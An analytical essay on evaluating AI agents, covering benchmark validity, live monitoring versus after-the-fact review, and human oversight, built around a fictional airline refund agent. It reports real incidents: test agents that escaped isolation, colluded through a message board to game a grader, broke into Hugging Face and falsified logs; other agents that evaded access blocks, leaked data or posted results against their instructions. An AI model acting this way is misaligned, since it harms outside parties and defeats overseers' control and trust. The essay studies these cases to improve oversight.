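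Others object that users want outcomes, so it doesn't matter how an agent achieved them. A passenger who receives her 240 euros needn't care which tool the agent called first. Kirgis and colleagues answer that tests are meant to predict later behaviour, and a success that depended on a quirk of the test environment may not recur. The objection is strong when the grader measures everything the user cares about under realistic conditions. τ-bench's grader doesn't, because it mostly compares database states. An agent that correctly refuses a refund but invents a rule to justify the refusal would usually pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) addresses this by auditing what the agent did separately from what it said about the policy.

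### Field trials and forecasts

Direct comparisons between test scores and results in use are rare. In METR's field trial from early 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. At the time, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems by themselves. These results are compatible because helping an expert with familiar code is a different task from fixing an isolated bug, but a forecast based on the score alone could have been badly wrong. The tools in the trial are now old.

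The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a collection of more than 300,000 real interactions. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee safe, clear answers. To learn whether scores predict behavior in use, we would also need to know whether models with weaker scores gave more unsafe or ambiguous answers.

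Companies hold much of the missing evidence. In the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions. An A/B test is a good way to find out which version works better, but a team with no benchmark scores for them can't tell whether the scores would have predicted the result.

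The most direct comparison so far is by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results.

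When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted 84% of the time whether it would rise or fall. In the categories that OpenAI also covers with a traditional test made of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the traditional test 54%, which is little better than guessing. Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the results.

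A harder baseline for the forecast to beat is the assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the forecast beat this baseline in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average by the measure the researchers had registered in advance. It did better where rates had changed a lot, beating the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves quite differently from the last one, which is when developers most need a warning.

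The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that if they had reproduced the environment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

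These forecasts mostly concern single chat replies, and agents are harder to simulate. Replaying a refund, for example, requires a booking system as it was at the time, and the new model must not be able to pay real money. Williams and colleagues tried a solution on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using its coding agent. A second model generated the tools' responses, using the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to identify the real run in each pair. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about what guessing would give. This is promising evidence that the simulations are realistic, but it is a weaker test than forecasting how a new agent will behave after release.

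Outsiders can use part of the method. Using a public collection of old ChatGPT conversations instead of private ones, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted in 63.9% of comparisons which of two models would misbehave more. But a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, whoever runs it.

### What would settle the question

A shorter post, also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, proposes that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". For the refund agent, the airline would keep the model and the scaffold fixed, record the benchmark scores of two versions, and publish a forecast of how many wrong refunds each will pay. It would then assign passengers to the two versions at random. Afterwards, staff who don't know which version handled a case would decide it again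 from the original records.

Such a trial is practical when errors are common. If one version gets 2% of refunds wrong and the other 3%, the airline needs to check about 3,800 refunds from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 3,000 refunds a week, it would have enough cases in under three weeks, and checking them at five minutes each would take about 640 hours.

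One trial would show which version is better for this airline, but it would be weak evidence about benchmarks in general, because even a useless score picks the better of two agents half the time. Five correct predictions in five independent trials would be more persuasive, since a useless score would achieve that only 3% of the time. The trials would have to cover different companies and scaffolds, and include pairs in which the benchmark favors one agent and a reliability measure favors the other. They should also compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, the previous version's error rate, as Williams and colleagues did. If the baseline predicts as well as the benchmark, a company that makes small updates would do better to spend its money measuring the agent it already runs. If scores keep picking the better agent even when the scaffold changes, the case for testing before release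 becomes much stronger.

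## How soon are failures caught, and at what cost?

Even an agent that does well in tests will sometimes pay the wrong customer. The airline can try to stop such payments with live checks, or review the records later and try to get the money back. Which is cheaper depends mostly on how much of the money the airline can still recover when somebody notices the mistake.

### A cost model with invented numbers

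Suppose an airline's AI agent pays 10,000 refunds a day. Ten of them are wrong, each for 200 euros, so without any checks the airline loses 2,000 euros a day. The numbers in this example are fictional.

Live checks cost the airline 500 euros a day, including the time staff spend on alarms, and stop nine of the ten wrong payments. The tenth costs 200 euros, for a total of 700. Reviewing the records later costs 100 euros a day, but all ten payments go out, for a loss of 2,000 euros. If the airline then recovers 90% of that loss, the total is 300 euros. If it recovers nothing, the total is 2,100.

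Let L be the daily loss without checks, s the share of it that live checks prevent, and r the share that a later review recovers. If the two methods cost A and B a day, live checks are cheaper when

A + (1 − s)L < B + (1 − r)L, or r < s − (A − B)/L.

Here the threshold is 0.9 − 400/2,000 = 0.7, so live checks are cheaper if the review recovers less than 70% of the loss. If each wrong payment were 2,000 euros, the threshold would rise to 88%. If each were 20 euros, the live checks would cost more than the 200 euros a day at risk.

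The share of the money that the airline can recover depends on the time to detection, the interval between a harmful action and someone responsible learning of it. Suppose the airline could recover 90% immediately, and that this share halves every 24 hours as recipients withdraw the money. It would fall to 70% after about nine hours. A review that found each error sooner than that would be cheaper than live checks. A review that took a full day would recover 45% and bring the total cost to 1,200 euros.

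Live checks may stop fewer than the assumed nine errors in ten. The two-stage check in Claude Code missed 17% of a small set of real overreaching actions, and at that rate the total for live checks would be 840 euros.

Errors in the model are also independent, but an agent that misreads a policy repeats the same mistake. In the earlier example, a weekly review would find the problem after all 72,000 euros had gone out, and a daily one after about 10,000. Engineers could then fix the cause. If the fix removed half of the ten daily errors in the model, the total for later review would fall from 300 euros to 200, or from 2,100 to 1,100 if the money can't be recovered.

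### How long detection took in 2026

The best-documented case is an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on agents supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its accompanying technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

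| What the agents did | When | Who noticed, and how | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet without permission | 26 May | An OpenAI team observed some of the activity | Days at most |
| Took administrator control of a software service inside OpenAI | 26 June | OpenAI's responders, after an outage and an alert on 5 July | 9 days |
| Got data out of Hugging Face's production servers | 11 July | Hugging Face, through AI-assisted analysis of its security data | Under 2.5 days |
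| The same intrusion | 11 July | OpenAI, by comparing credentials with Hugging Face on 20 July | 9 days |
| Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | OpenAI, through a security alert | Same day |

The figure of two and a half days is an upper limit. The first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access, so Hugging Face must have noticed the intrusion within 58 hours of that leak. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

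OpenAI took much longer to learn that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and it found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had stored. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked.

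In March, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the exposure took two hours to catch, though fewer details are public about this case. Two hours is quick compared with nine days, but it may be too slow for leaked data, because the exposure can't be undone once someone has seen the data.

A fast response can achieve little once information is public, as a small incident at OpenAI shows. During an internal test, a model built to work alone for long periods posted a result to a public GitHub page, although its instructions said to post only to an internal chat. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says staff quickly closed the post. Other participants in the same public contest had already seen the method, and six successive record submissions cite it. The result was a harmless improvement in training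 a small language model, but a trade secret would have spread the same way.

These intervals can't show which kind of monitoring is faster on average, because they leave out the slowest cases, the failures nobody has noticed yet.

### Alerts that didn't stop the agents

In the Hugging Face case, much of the delay came after the first warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

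The second alert, on 5 July, led OpenAI to take the service offline, rebuild it and remove the agents' access. But the leaders running the response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although an OpenAI team had seen agents using it in late May. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees, saying that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. A faster detector would have helped little on 27 June, because the alert had already arrived and staff had investigated it. OpenAI lacked a rule for stopping the run until somebody could explain such a finding.

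Time to detection therefore needs to be split into parts. An alarm can go off within a minute but go unread for a day and lead to no action for a week, while the refund agent keeps paying refunds. An airline that measures only how fast its software raises alarms would miss most of that delay.

### What live checks could have caught

OpenAI was already monitoring its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the tests that led to the agents' breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

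That claim is plausible, because the agents often said openly what they were doing. One wrote that its attack on an outside company was "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI had improved its monitoring for this type of behaviour after studying the incident, so testing it on the same incident is weaker evidence that it would catch a new one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. If the monitor raised fifty alerts a day, staff might have ignored the one about the intrusion.

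OpenAI also tested a second safeguard, a model that reviews risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Unlike an alert, it can block an action without waiting for a person to respond. OpenAI already recommended the safeguard to customers but had not applied it to these tests.

A much simpler check might have helped in an Australian case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of the country's Medicare statistics service, according to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*. Software could count the refusals when an agent keeps trying, and pause it after the third. It shouldn't pause the agent after just one, since links break and pages move.

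The long-running model at OpenAI shows why a monitor has to look at more than one action. OpenAI saw the model take steps that each looked acceptable but together got around a restriction. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory so far. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then restored limited access and says it hasn't observed any serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

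To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI didn't publish a detection rate. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

The severity ratings may also be unreliable. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out. If OpenAI rated it as low-severity because no harm resulted, the rating partly reflects luck. Similarly, an airline shouldn't count a wrong payment of 50,000 euros as minor just because the payment failed while the bank's system was down.

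Few detection rates have been measured for monitors in everyday use. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code are among the few that include both misses and false alarms, but the sample included only 52 overreaching actions.

### What only a later review revealed

Live monitoring could have stopped the agents without explaining why so many of them misbehaved. OpenAI found much of the explanation by comparing runs afterwards. Agents stuck on tasks they couldn't solve had looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

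That finding suggests remedies that blocking the action alone would not, such as removing impossible tasks or rewarding agents for reporting that a task is broken. OpenAI also looked back at training runs and found a trend that no single run would have shown. One of the models involved had increasingly probed its surroundings during training, and had sometimes been rewarded for it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated grader worked. The agents expected the grader to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, and many agents continued the attack with no benefit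 to their scores.

Learning this was slow and expensive. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying some 1,300 transcripts and running experiments. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided, or roughly $300 per transcript. These transcripts were extremely long, and a refund conversation would cost far less to review. They published their findings on 26 August, almost seven weeks after the agents set up the message board used in the attack.

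Even at that price, they couldn't read everything themselves and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes them as saying the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". The overall counts are probably sound, but the agents' classification of 70,000 messages is only approximate.

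Later review also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts to show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but they may refer to different copies of the records.

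One protection is to compare the agent's log with records that the agent can't alter. Hugging Face says it did this when it reconstructed the intrusion, matching about 17,600 recovered actions with logs from its own platform (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The airline could compare the payments its agent reports with the bank's statement.

Hugging Face's first analysis was much faster than the outside investigation at OpenAI, though its scope was narrower. Hugging Face wanted to know what the attacker had touched and which credentials to replace. It used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 events and says this took hours instead of days. It lost time at first because the commercial models it tried refused to process the attack data, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines. A company that plans to rely on after-the-fact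 review should therefore test its tools before it needs them.

### What monitoring costs

The computing cost of Anthropic's tiered classifiers is estimated at about 1% of the cost of running the model, while Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent could cost as much as running it. The estimates differ so much partly because a classifier that reads one answer processes less than a monitor that follows an agent through dozens of steps.

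Suppose the airline's agent costs 5 cents per payment to run, or 500 euros a day. Monitoring as expensive as the agent would add 500 euros a day, the classifiers' overhead before tiering (23%) would add 115, and an overhead of 1% would add 5.

Staff time then becomes the larger expense. At five minutes per alarm and 30 euros per hour of staff time, each alarm costs 2.50 euros to review. A detector that wrongly flags 0.4% of payments, as Claude Code's two-stage check did with tool calls, would produce 40 false alarms a day and cost 100 euros. One that wrongly flags 8.5%, as the fast first stage did alone, would cost about 2,100 euros a day, more than the airline would lose with no checks.

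With the cheapest computing and the lower false-alarm rate, live checks that still stop nine errors in ten would cost 305 euros a day: 5 for computing, 100 for staff and 200 for the missed payment. A later review that recovers 90% of the loss costs almost the same, at 300 euros. Better technology could therefore make live checks worthwhile even for payments that are fairly easy to reverse, as long as alarms stay rare.

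The number of alerts depends on where engineers set the threshold. Boston and colleagues flag most scores that are at least two standard deviations worse than average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% will fall beyond that threshold even when nothing is wrong. An airline that applied the rule to 10,000 payments a day would get about 230 alerts a day from each score it tracked. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would cut this to about 14 but would miss more real errors.

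Even after the alerts are sorted, staff may have too many to review. In their auditing test, the rules sent 23 findings from 220 runs to people, excluding those caused by a quirk of the simulator. At that rate, 10,000 refunds a day would produce more than 1,000 findings for staff, or 87 hours of work at five minutes each. Auditing documents is more complicated than issuing refunds, so the airline's figures would differ, but it should estimate them before it hires anyone. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of professionals in security operations centres, who handle thousands of alerts a day, experience burnout.

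A company has to pay to analyse records as well as to store them, and the outside investigation at OpenAI suggests that analysis alone can be a major expense.

Checking also causes delay. An automated check can take a few millionths of a second if it applies a rule about the form of a call, or as long as a language model needs to read a long trajectory. People take much longer. After the July intrusion, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders must then pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

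A response within an hour would have been soon enough to limit the spread of the Hugging Face intrusion, since the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to controlling several clusters. But it would have been too late to protect the first credentials, which the agents posted to their message board 26 minutes after the first leak. OpenAI is working on systems that would automatically end a test if nobody responds, and is working toward fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

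### Holding some actions and reviewing the rest

A company can use different monitoring methods for different actions by the same agent. Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to monitor high-stakes deployments more heavily, and the same reasoning applies to a single agent's actions. The airline can require a live check before sending any payment it couldn't get back, and review the others later.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 daily payments, including two of the ten errors, go out by instant transfer and the airline can never recover them. It can recover 90% of the money lost through the other eight errors. If each method's cost is proportional to the number of payments it covers, the daily totals in euros are as follows.

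| Design | Checking | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live checks on every payment | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Later review of every payment | 100 | 560 | 660 |
| Live checks on instant transfers, later review of the rest | 180 | 200 | 380 |

The combined design is much cheaper here because it uses live checks only where a later review can't help. The advantage shrinks if live checks have high fixed costs. If 300 of the 500 euros went on software that costs the same however many payments it covers, the combined design would cost 620 euros, only 40 euros less than later review alone.

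The airline then has to decide how closely to review the remaining payments. One in a thousand is wrong, and finding it recovers 180 euros on average, so reviewing a random payment is worth 18 cents. Software that costs less than 18 cents per payment is worth using on all of them if it catches nearly every error. Human review costs 2.50 euros per payment, so it is worthwhile only for those with at least a 1.4% chance of being wrong. A payment with a flag that is right one time in six is well above that threshold.

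By this calculation, having people read a random sample loses money, but the airline should do it anyway because nothing else in the system shows what the software misses. Reading 50 random payments a day would cost 125 euros and be enough to reveal a recurring error soon.

A combined design can fail if the airline sorts actions wrongly. Waghmare and Sufi found that even a careful classification by reversibility left many tools in dispute. Reversible actions can also add up to an irreversible result. For example, an agent might make hundreds of small corrections to customer records, and nobody can tell afterwards which ones were right. The airline therefore needs live checks on both individual payments and running totals, such as the number of records changed in an hour.

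Pausing works well as the default response because it is usually reversible. If OpenAI's monitor wrongly pauses the long-running model, the user loses some time, reads the alert and lets the model continue. False alarms are therefore more tolerable than they would be if the monitor cancelled work outright. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. Some pauses still cause harm, for instance if the agent is halfway through rebooking a passenger whose flight leaves in an hour.

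The two methods also improve each other. When a Friday review shows that the agent has misread a clause, engineers can turn the correct reading into a fixed rule that blocks the same mistake from Monday. OpenAI similarly turned the long-running model's observed failures into new tests, and it reports that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use.

Somebody must also have the authority to act on what the monitoring finds. OpenAI is now writing down which findings staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The airline could state in one sentence that the clerk on duty may suspend the agent without asking anyone, and that only a manager who has read the findings may restart it.

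### Data that would settle the trade-off

Two of the open questions Rao and colleagues list are how often to monitor and how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people check. Judging by the cost model, a company could answer both for its own agent by measuring a few quantities.

One is the share of errors that the live checks stop. To measure it on real payments, someone has to find the errors that the checks missed. At ten errors a day, collecting 140 of them would mean deciding two weeks of payments again, which would take more than 11,000 hours. The airline could instead plant 140 wrong refunds to invented passengers and count how many the checks stop. If the true share is about 90%, this would estimate it to within about five percentage points. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so the airline should copy them from past mistakes.

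Another is the share of money that a later review recovers. To measure it, the airline could let through a random half of the wrong payments that its live checks flag, then try to get the money back. About 80 such payments would be enough to estimate the recovery rate to within ten percentage points either way, and so to tell whether it was close to the 70% threshold. At four or five a day, the trial would take less than three weeks. It would risk only the airline's own money, up to 16,000 euros. Nobody should run such a trial with actions that could harm other people.

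The airline would also need to record times for each error, such as when the agent acted, when the first alarm went off, when a person looked at it, when the agent stopped, and when the money came back. The airline could then tell whether to spend more on detectors or on staff who can respond at night.

Trials like these can't measure how quickly a company would notice something as rare as the July intrusion. To measure that, companies would have to pool their incidents, including near misses and alarms that staff dismissed. Rao and colleagues found that a lack of shared incident data is one obstacle to every kind of monitoring they studied. OpenAI's account of July is unusually detailed, but it covers only one company's tests over a few months.

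## Do human overseers notice errors?

A person who approves refunds, or answers alarms from a live monitor, can prevent a loss only if she recognises the error. Researchers doubted that people could do this reliably long before AI agents existed. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its human operator is to take over. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary of her argument, operators lose both their skills and their awareness of what the system is doing, so they perform worst in the rare cases when they are most needed. For example, an airline's agent might handle routine refunds and leave the rest to a clerk, who then no longer sees the routine refunds that taught earlier clerks what a normal fare looks like.

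Later research identified several ways attention fails. A clerk with automation bias may look at a refund carefully and still defer to the agent. Anchoring has a similar effect because her own estimate moves towards the agent's figure once she has seen it. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention from approving many requests in a row. A tired clerk may not look at all. A break could help her, but it would do little for a rested clerk who trusts the agent too much.

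Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise systems that people can't check. If an agency promises that an official will review every decision, the public may accept an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. The argument depends on how many errors the official catches. If she catches few, the promise makes the system more acceptable without making it safer.

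### Approval rates don't measure detection

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests. This rate doesn't show whether users caught the harmful ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A user who refuses all 10, plus 60 others because she prefers a different approach, accepts 93%. A user who accepts all 10 and refuses 70 harmless requests also accepts 93%. Telling the two users apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

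The share of errors caught isn't enough either, because a clerk who refuses everything catches them all. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the share of errors that a person catches, H, with the share of correct items that she wrongly rejects, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A clerk who guesses scores 0. One who catches 80% of wrong refunds and rejects 20% of right ones scores about 1.7. One who catches 60% and rejects 2% scores about 2.3. The second of these clerks is better at telling wrong refunds from right ones, even though she lets more wrong ones through. If she became more suspicious, she could catch 80% of wrong refunds while rejecting only about 7% of right ones.

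Measuring how often human overseers notice errors requires a known set of errors. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) note in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that controlled studies of AI oversight have mostly used artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. They instead asked working developers how they oversee agents, which gives a realistic picture of oversight but no detection rate.

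### How 17 developers oversee their agents

The researchers interviewed 17 developers by video, for about an hour each, in July and August 2025. They recruited through professional contacts and referrals, and accepted only people who used agents for work at least weekly. Twelve used them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The interviewer let each participant explain what oversight meant to them and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run. The team then grouped the developers' own phrases into themes over three rounds of analysis.

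Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and cut large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and the few who did only skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were small, and a short run leaves little to watch. Developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer found that the agent didn't get back on track after a correction, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

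Developers talked most about reviewing the results, which they did more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because they had only a superficial understanding of code they hadn't written. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else.

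They coped by taking shortcuts. Five developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did. One reported looking at the plan and the end result and not caring what happened in between. A sound plan can still end in a wrong payment, as with the 420-euro refund.

Others relied on passing tests. One developer argued that nobody needs to read the code if people review the tests and take full responsibility for them. This is defensible, but the condition is hard to meet. In METR's study of agents' code, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Some developers also let the agent write the tests, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the test that should expose it.

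Many also skimmed summaries, lists of functions or diagrams, some of which the agent had produced. And they deferred to the agent on subjects they didn't know well. One, who hadn't known the programming language a month earlier, reviewed every line of a feature, found that "they looked legit", and shipped it. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. If each agent is wrong on 10% of tasks, independently of the other, both are wrong on only 1%. But agents trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and then they can agree on a wrong answer far more often.

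The researchers disagreed at first about whether these shortcuts were risky or just a way of coping. They eventually agreed that the shortcuts are imperfect but necessary, because nobody can check everything. The interviews can't show how many errors developers miss by using them, since no one inspected the code and developers can't report mistakes they never noticed. The participants were also skilled people at well-resourced companies who gave agents fairly small tasks, and not watching would be riskier on longer runs.

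### What users do in practice

Records of behaviour don't depend on what people remember or how they want to appear. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

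Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that both rates are low, and that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps alone. The rates don't measure how many errors users noticed, because most of the steps they left alone may have been fine.

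In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The second figure fits the developers who judged a run by how long it took. Other reasons included having received enough help or wanting to take the next step themselves. If the same mix applied to experienced users, they would correct or inform the agent in about 3 turns out of 100. A language model sorted the reasons, so the shares are approximate.

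People seem less involved in complex work, where errors are probably harder to spot. When agents built by Anthropic's customers worked on the simplest tasks, 87% of their actions showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The employees may have been right to trust the agent more, but interventions would also have fallen if they had stopped checking its work. The success rate doesn't show whether they noticed the remaining failures.

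### The supply of attention

Agents now produce more than their users have time to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read all of their agents' output. Employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents.

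Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports another finding from the same research, that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This figure doesn't show how many hours people spent checking, because it counts sessions and combines setup with supervision. Anthropic's figure of 20 hours a week for the average Claude Code user doesn't show this either, because it measures use of the tool.

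Business Today reports that agents spend about 80% of session time waiting for human input, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes 80% of session delays to that waiting. These are different measures, but human attention is the bottleneck in both. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the research doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If an idle agent costs little, a company has no reason to rush its reviewers.

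Suppose the airline runs 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour, and sends a tenth of the calls to people, who need two minutes for each. The number of reviewers it needs at any time is

50 × 20 × 0.1 × 2 / 60 = 3.3.

If agents sent 100 approval requests an hour and each took two minutes to review, four reviewers would each spend 50 minutes of every hour on approvals. Three reviewers would fall behind by 10 requests an hour, or 80 by the end of an eight-hour shift. A single reviewer would have 36 seconds for each request. If the agents ran day and night, reviewing their requests would take 560 hours a week, or 14 full-time jobs.

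The work would also be monotonous. If one request in 100 is harmful, each of the four reviewers sees a harmful one about every four hours, after 99 harmless ones. Even if the airline could afford their salaries, the reviewers might stop expecting to find anything.

### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight "degrades the overseer". People who hand work to agents practise it less, so their skill and judgment decline and they lose track of what the system is doing. They then catch fewer errors. If careless approvals also become training data, the next overseer's job may get even harder.

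The loss of practice is plausible, but it doesn't affect everyone in the same way. Some interviewed developers felt they were losing touch with code they no longer wrote. At Anthropic, however, managers doubled the number of code changes they submitted, according to Business Today, so agents got some people more involved with the code. Hochstein draws on cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science from the early 1980s, which holds that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. Developers who oversee agents may become less fluent at writing code but better at predicting which mistakes an agent will make.

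The evidence that people's skills decline when they use AI comes mostly from systems other than agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study at several medical centres, which suggested that endoscopists risk losing skills after exposure to AI in colonoscopy. The study is relevant because the doctors' work was skilled and had real consequences, but an observational study can't exclude other causes. They also cite a study that recorded reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. This is weaker evidence, because people whose brains do less during an assisted task may still be able to do the task alone.

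For agents, it is harder to establish whether lost skill leads to missed errors. Research on automation since the 1990s has described an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who watch passively lose awareness of the situation they may have to take over. One interviewed developer took a long time to change a font size because they hadn't written the code. This shows slower repair, but it doesn't show that the developer missed an error.

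Careless approvals may train agents to be harder to check. This is still a hypothesis, but Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence for parts of it, such as findings that users prefer models that flatter them and that agents sometimes fabricate files to conceal failures. If an agent could predict what its overseer won't inspect, it could hide its mistakes there.

Overseers who haven't lost any skill can still miss errors if they lack the information to spot them. A clerk whose screen doesn't show the fare, for example, would miss the 420-euro refund.

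Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The comparison is good, but the reply doesn't show that the effects are large, because it relies on self-reports and the essay study.

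Others expect better tools and explanations to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these are part of the answer, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can anchor the reader's judgment and don't relieve fatigue after a long session. The point about fatigue is their strongest, because even a perfect display doesn't help an overseer who has stopped reading it.

The third view is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences can't guarantee it if the people giving the feedback are poor judges. An airline deciding how to check refunds this year can't rely on a future agent in any case.

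### Remedies

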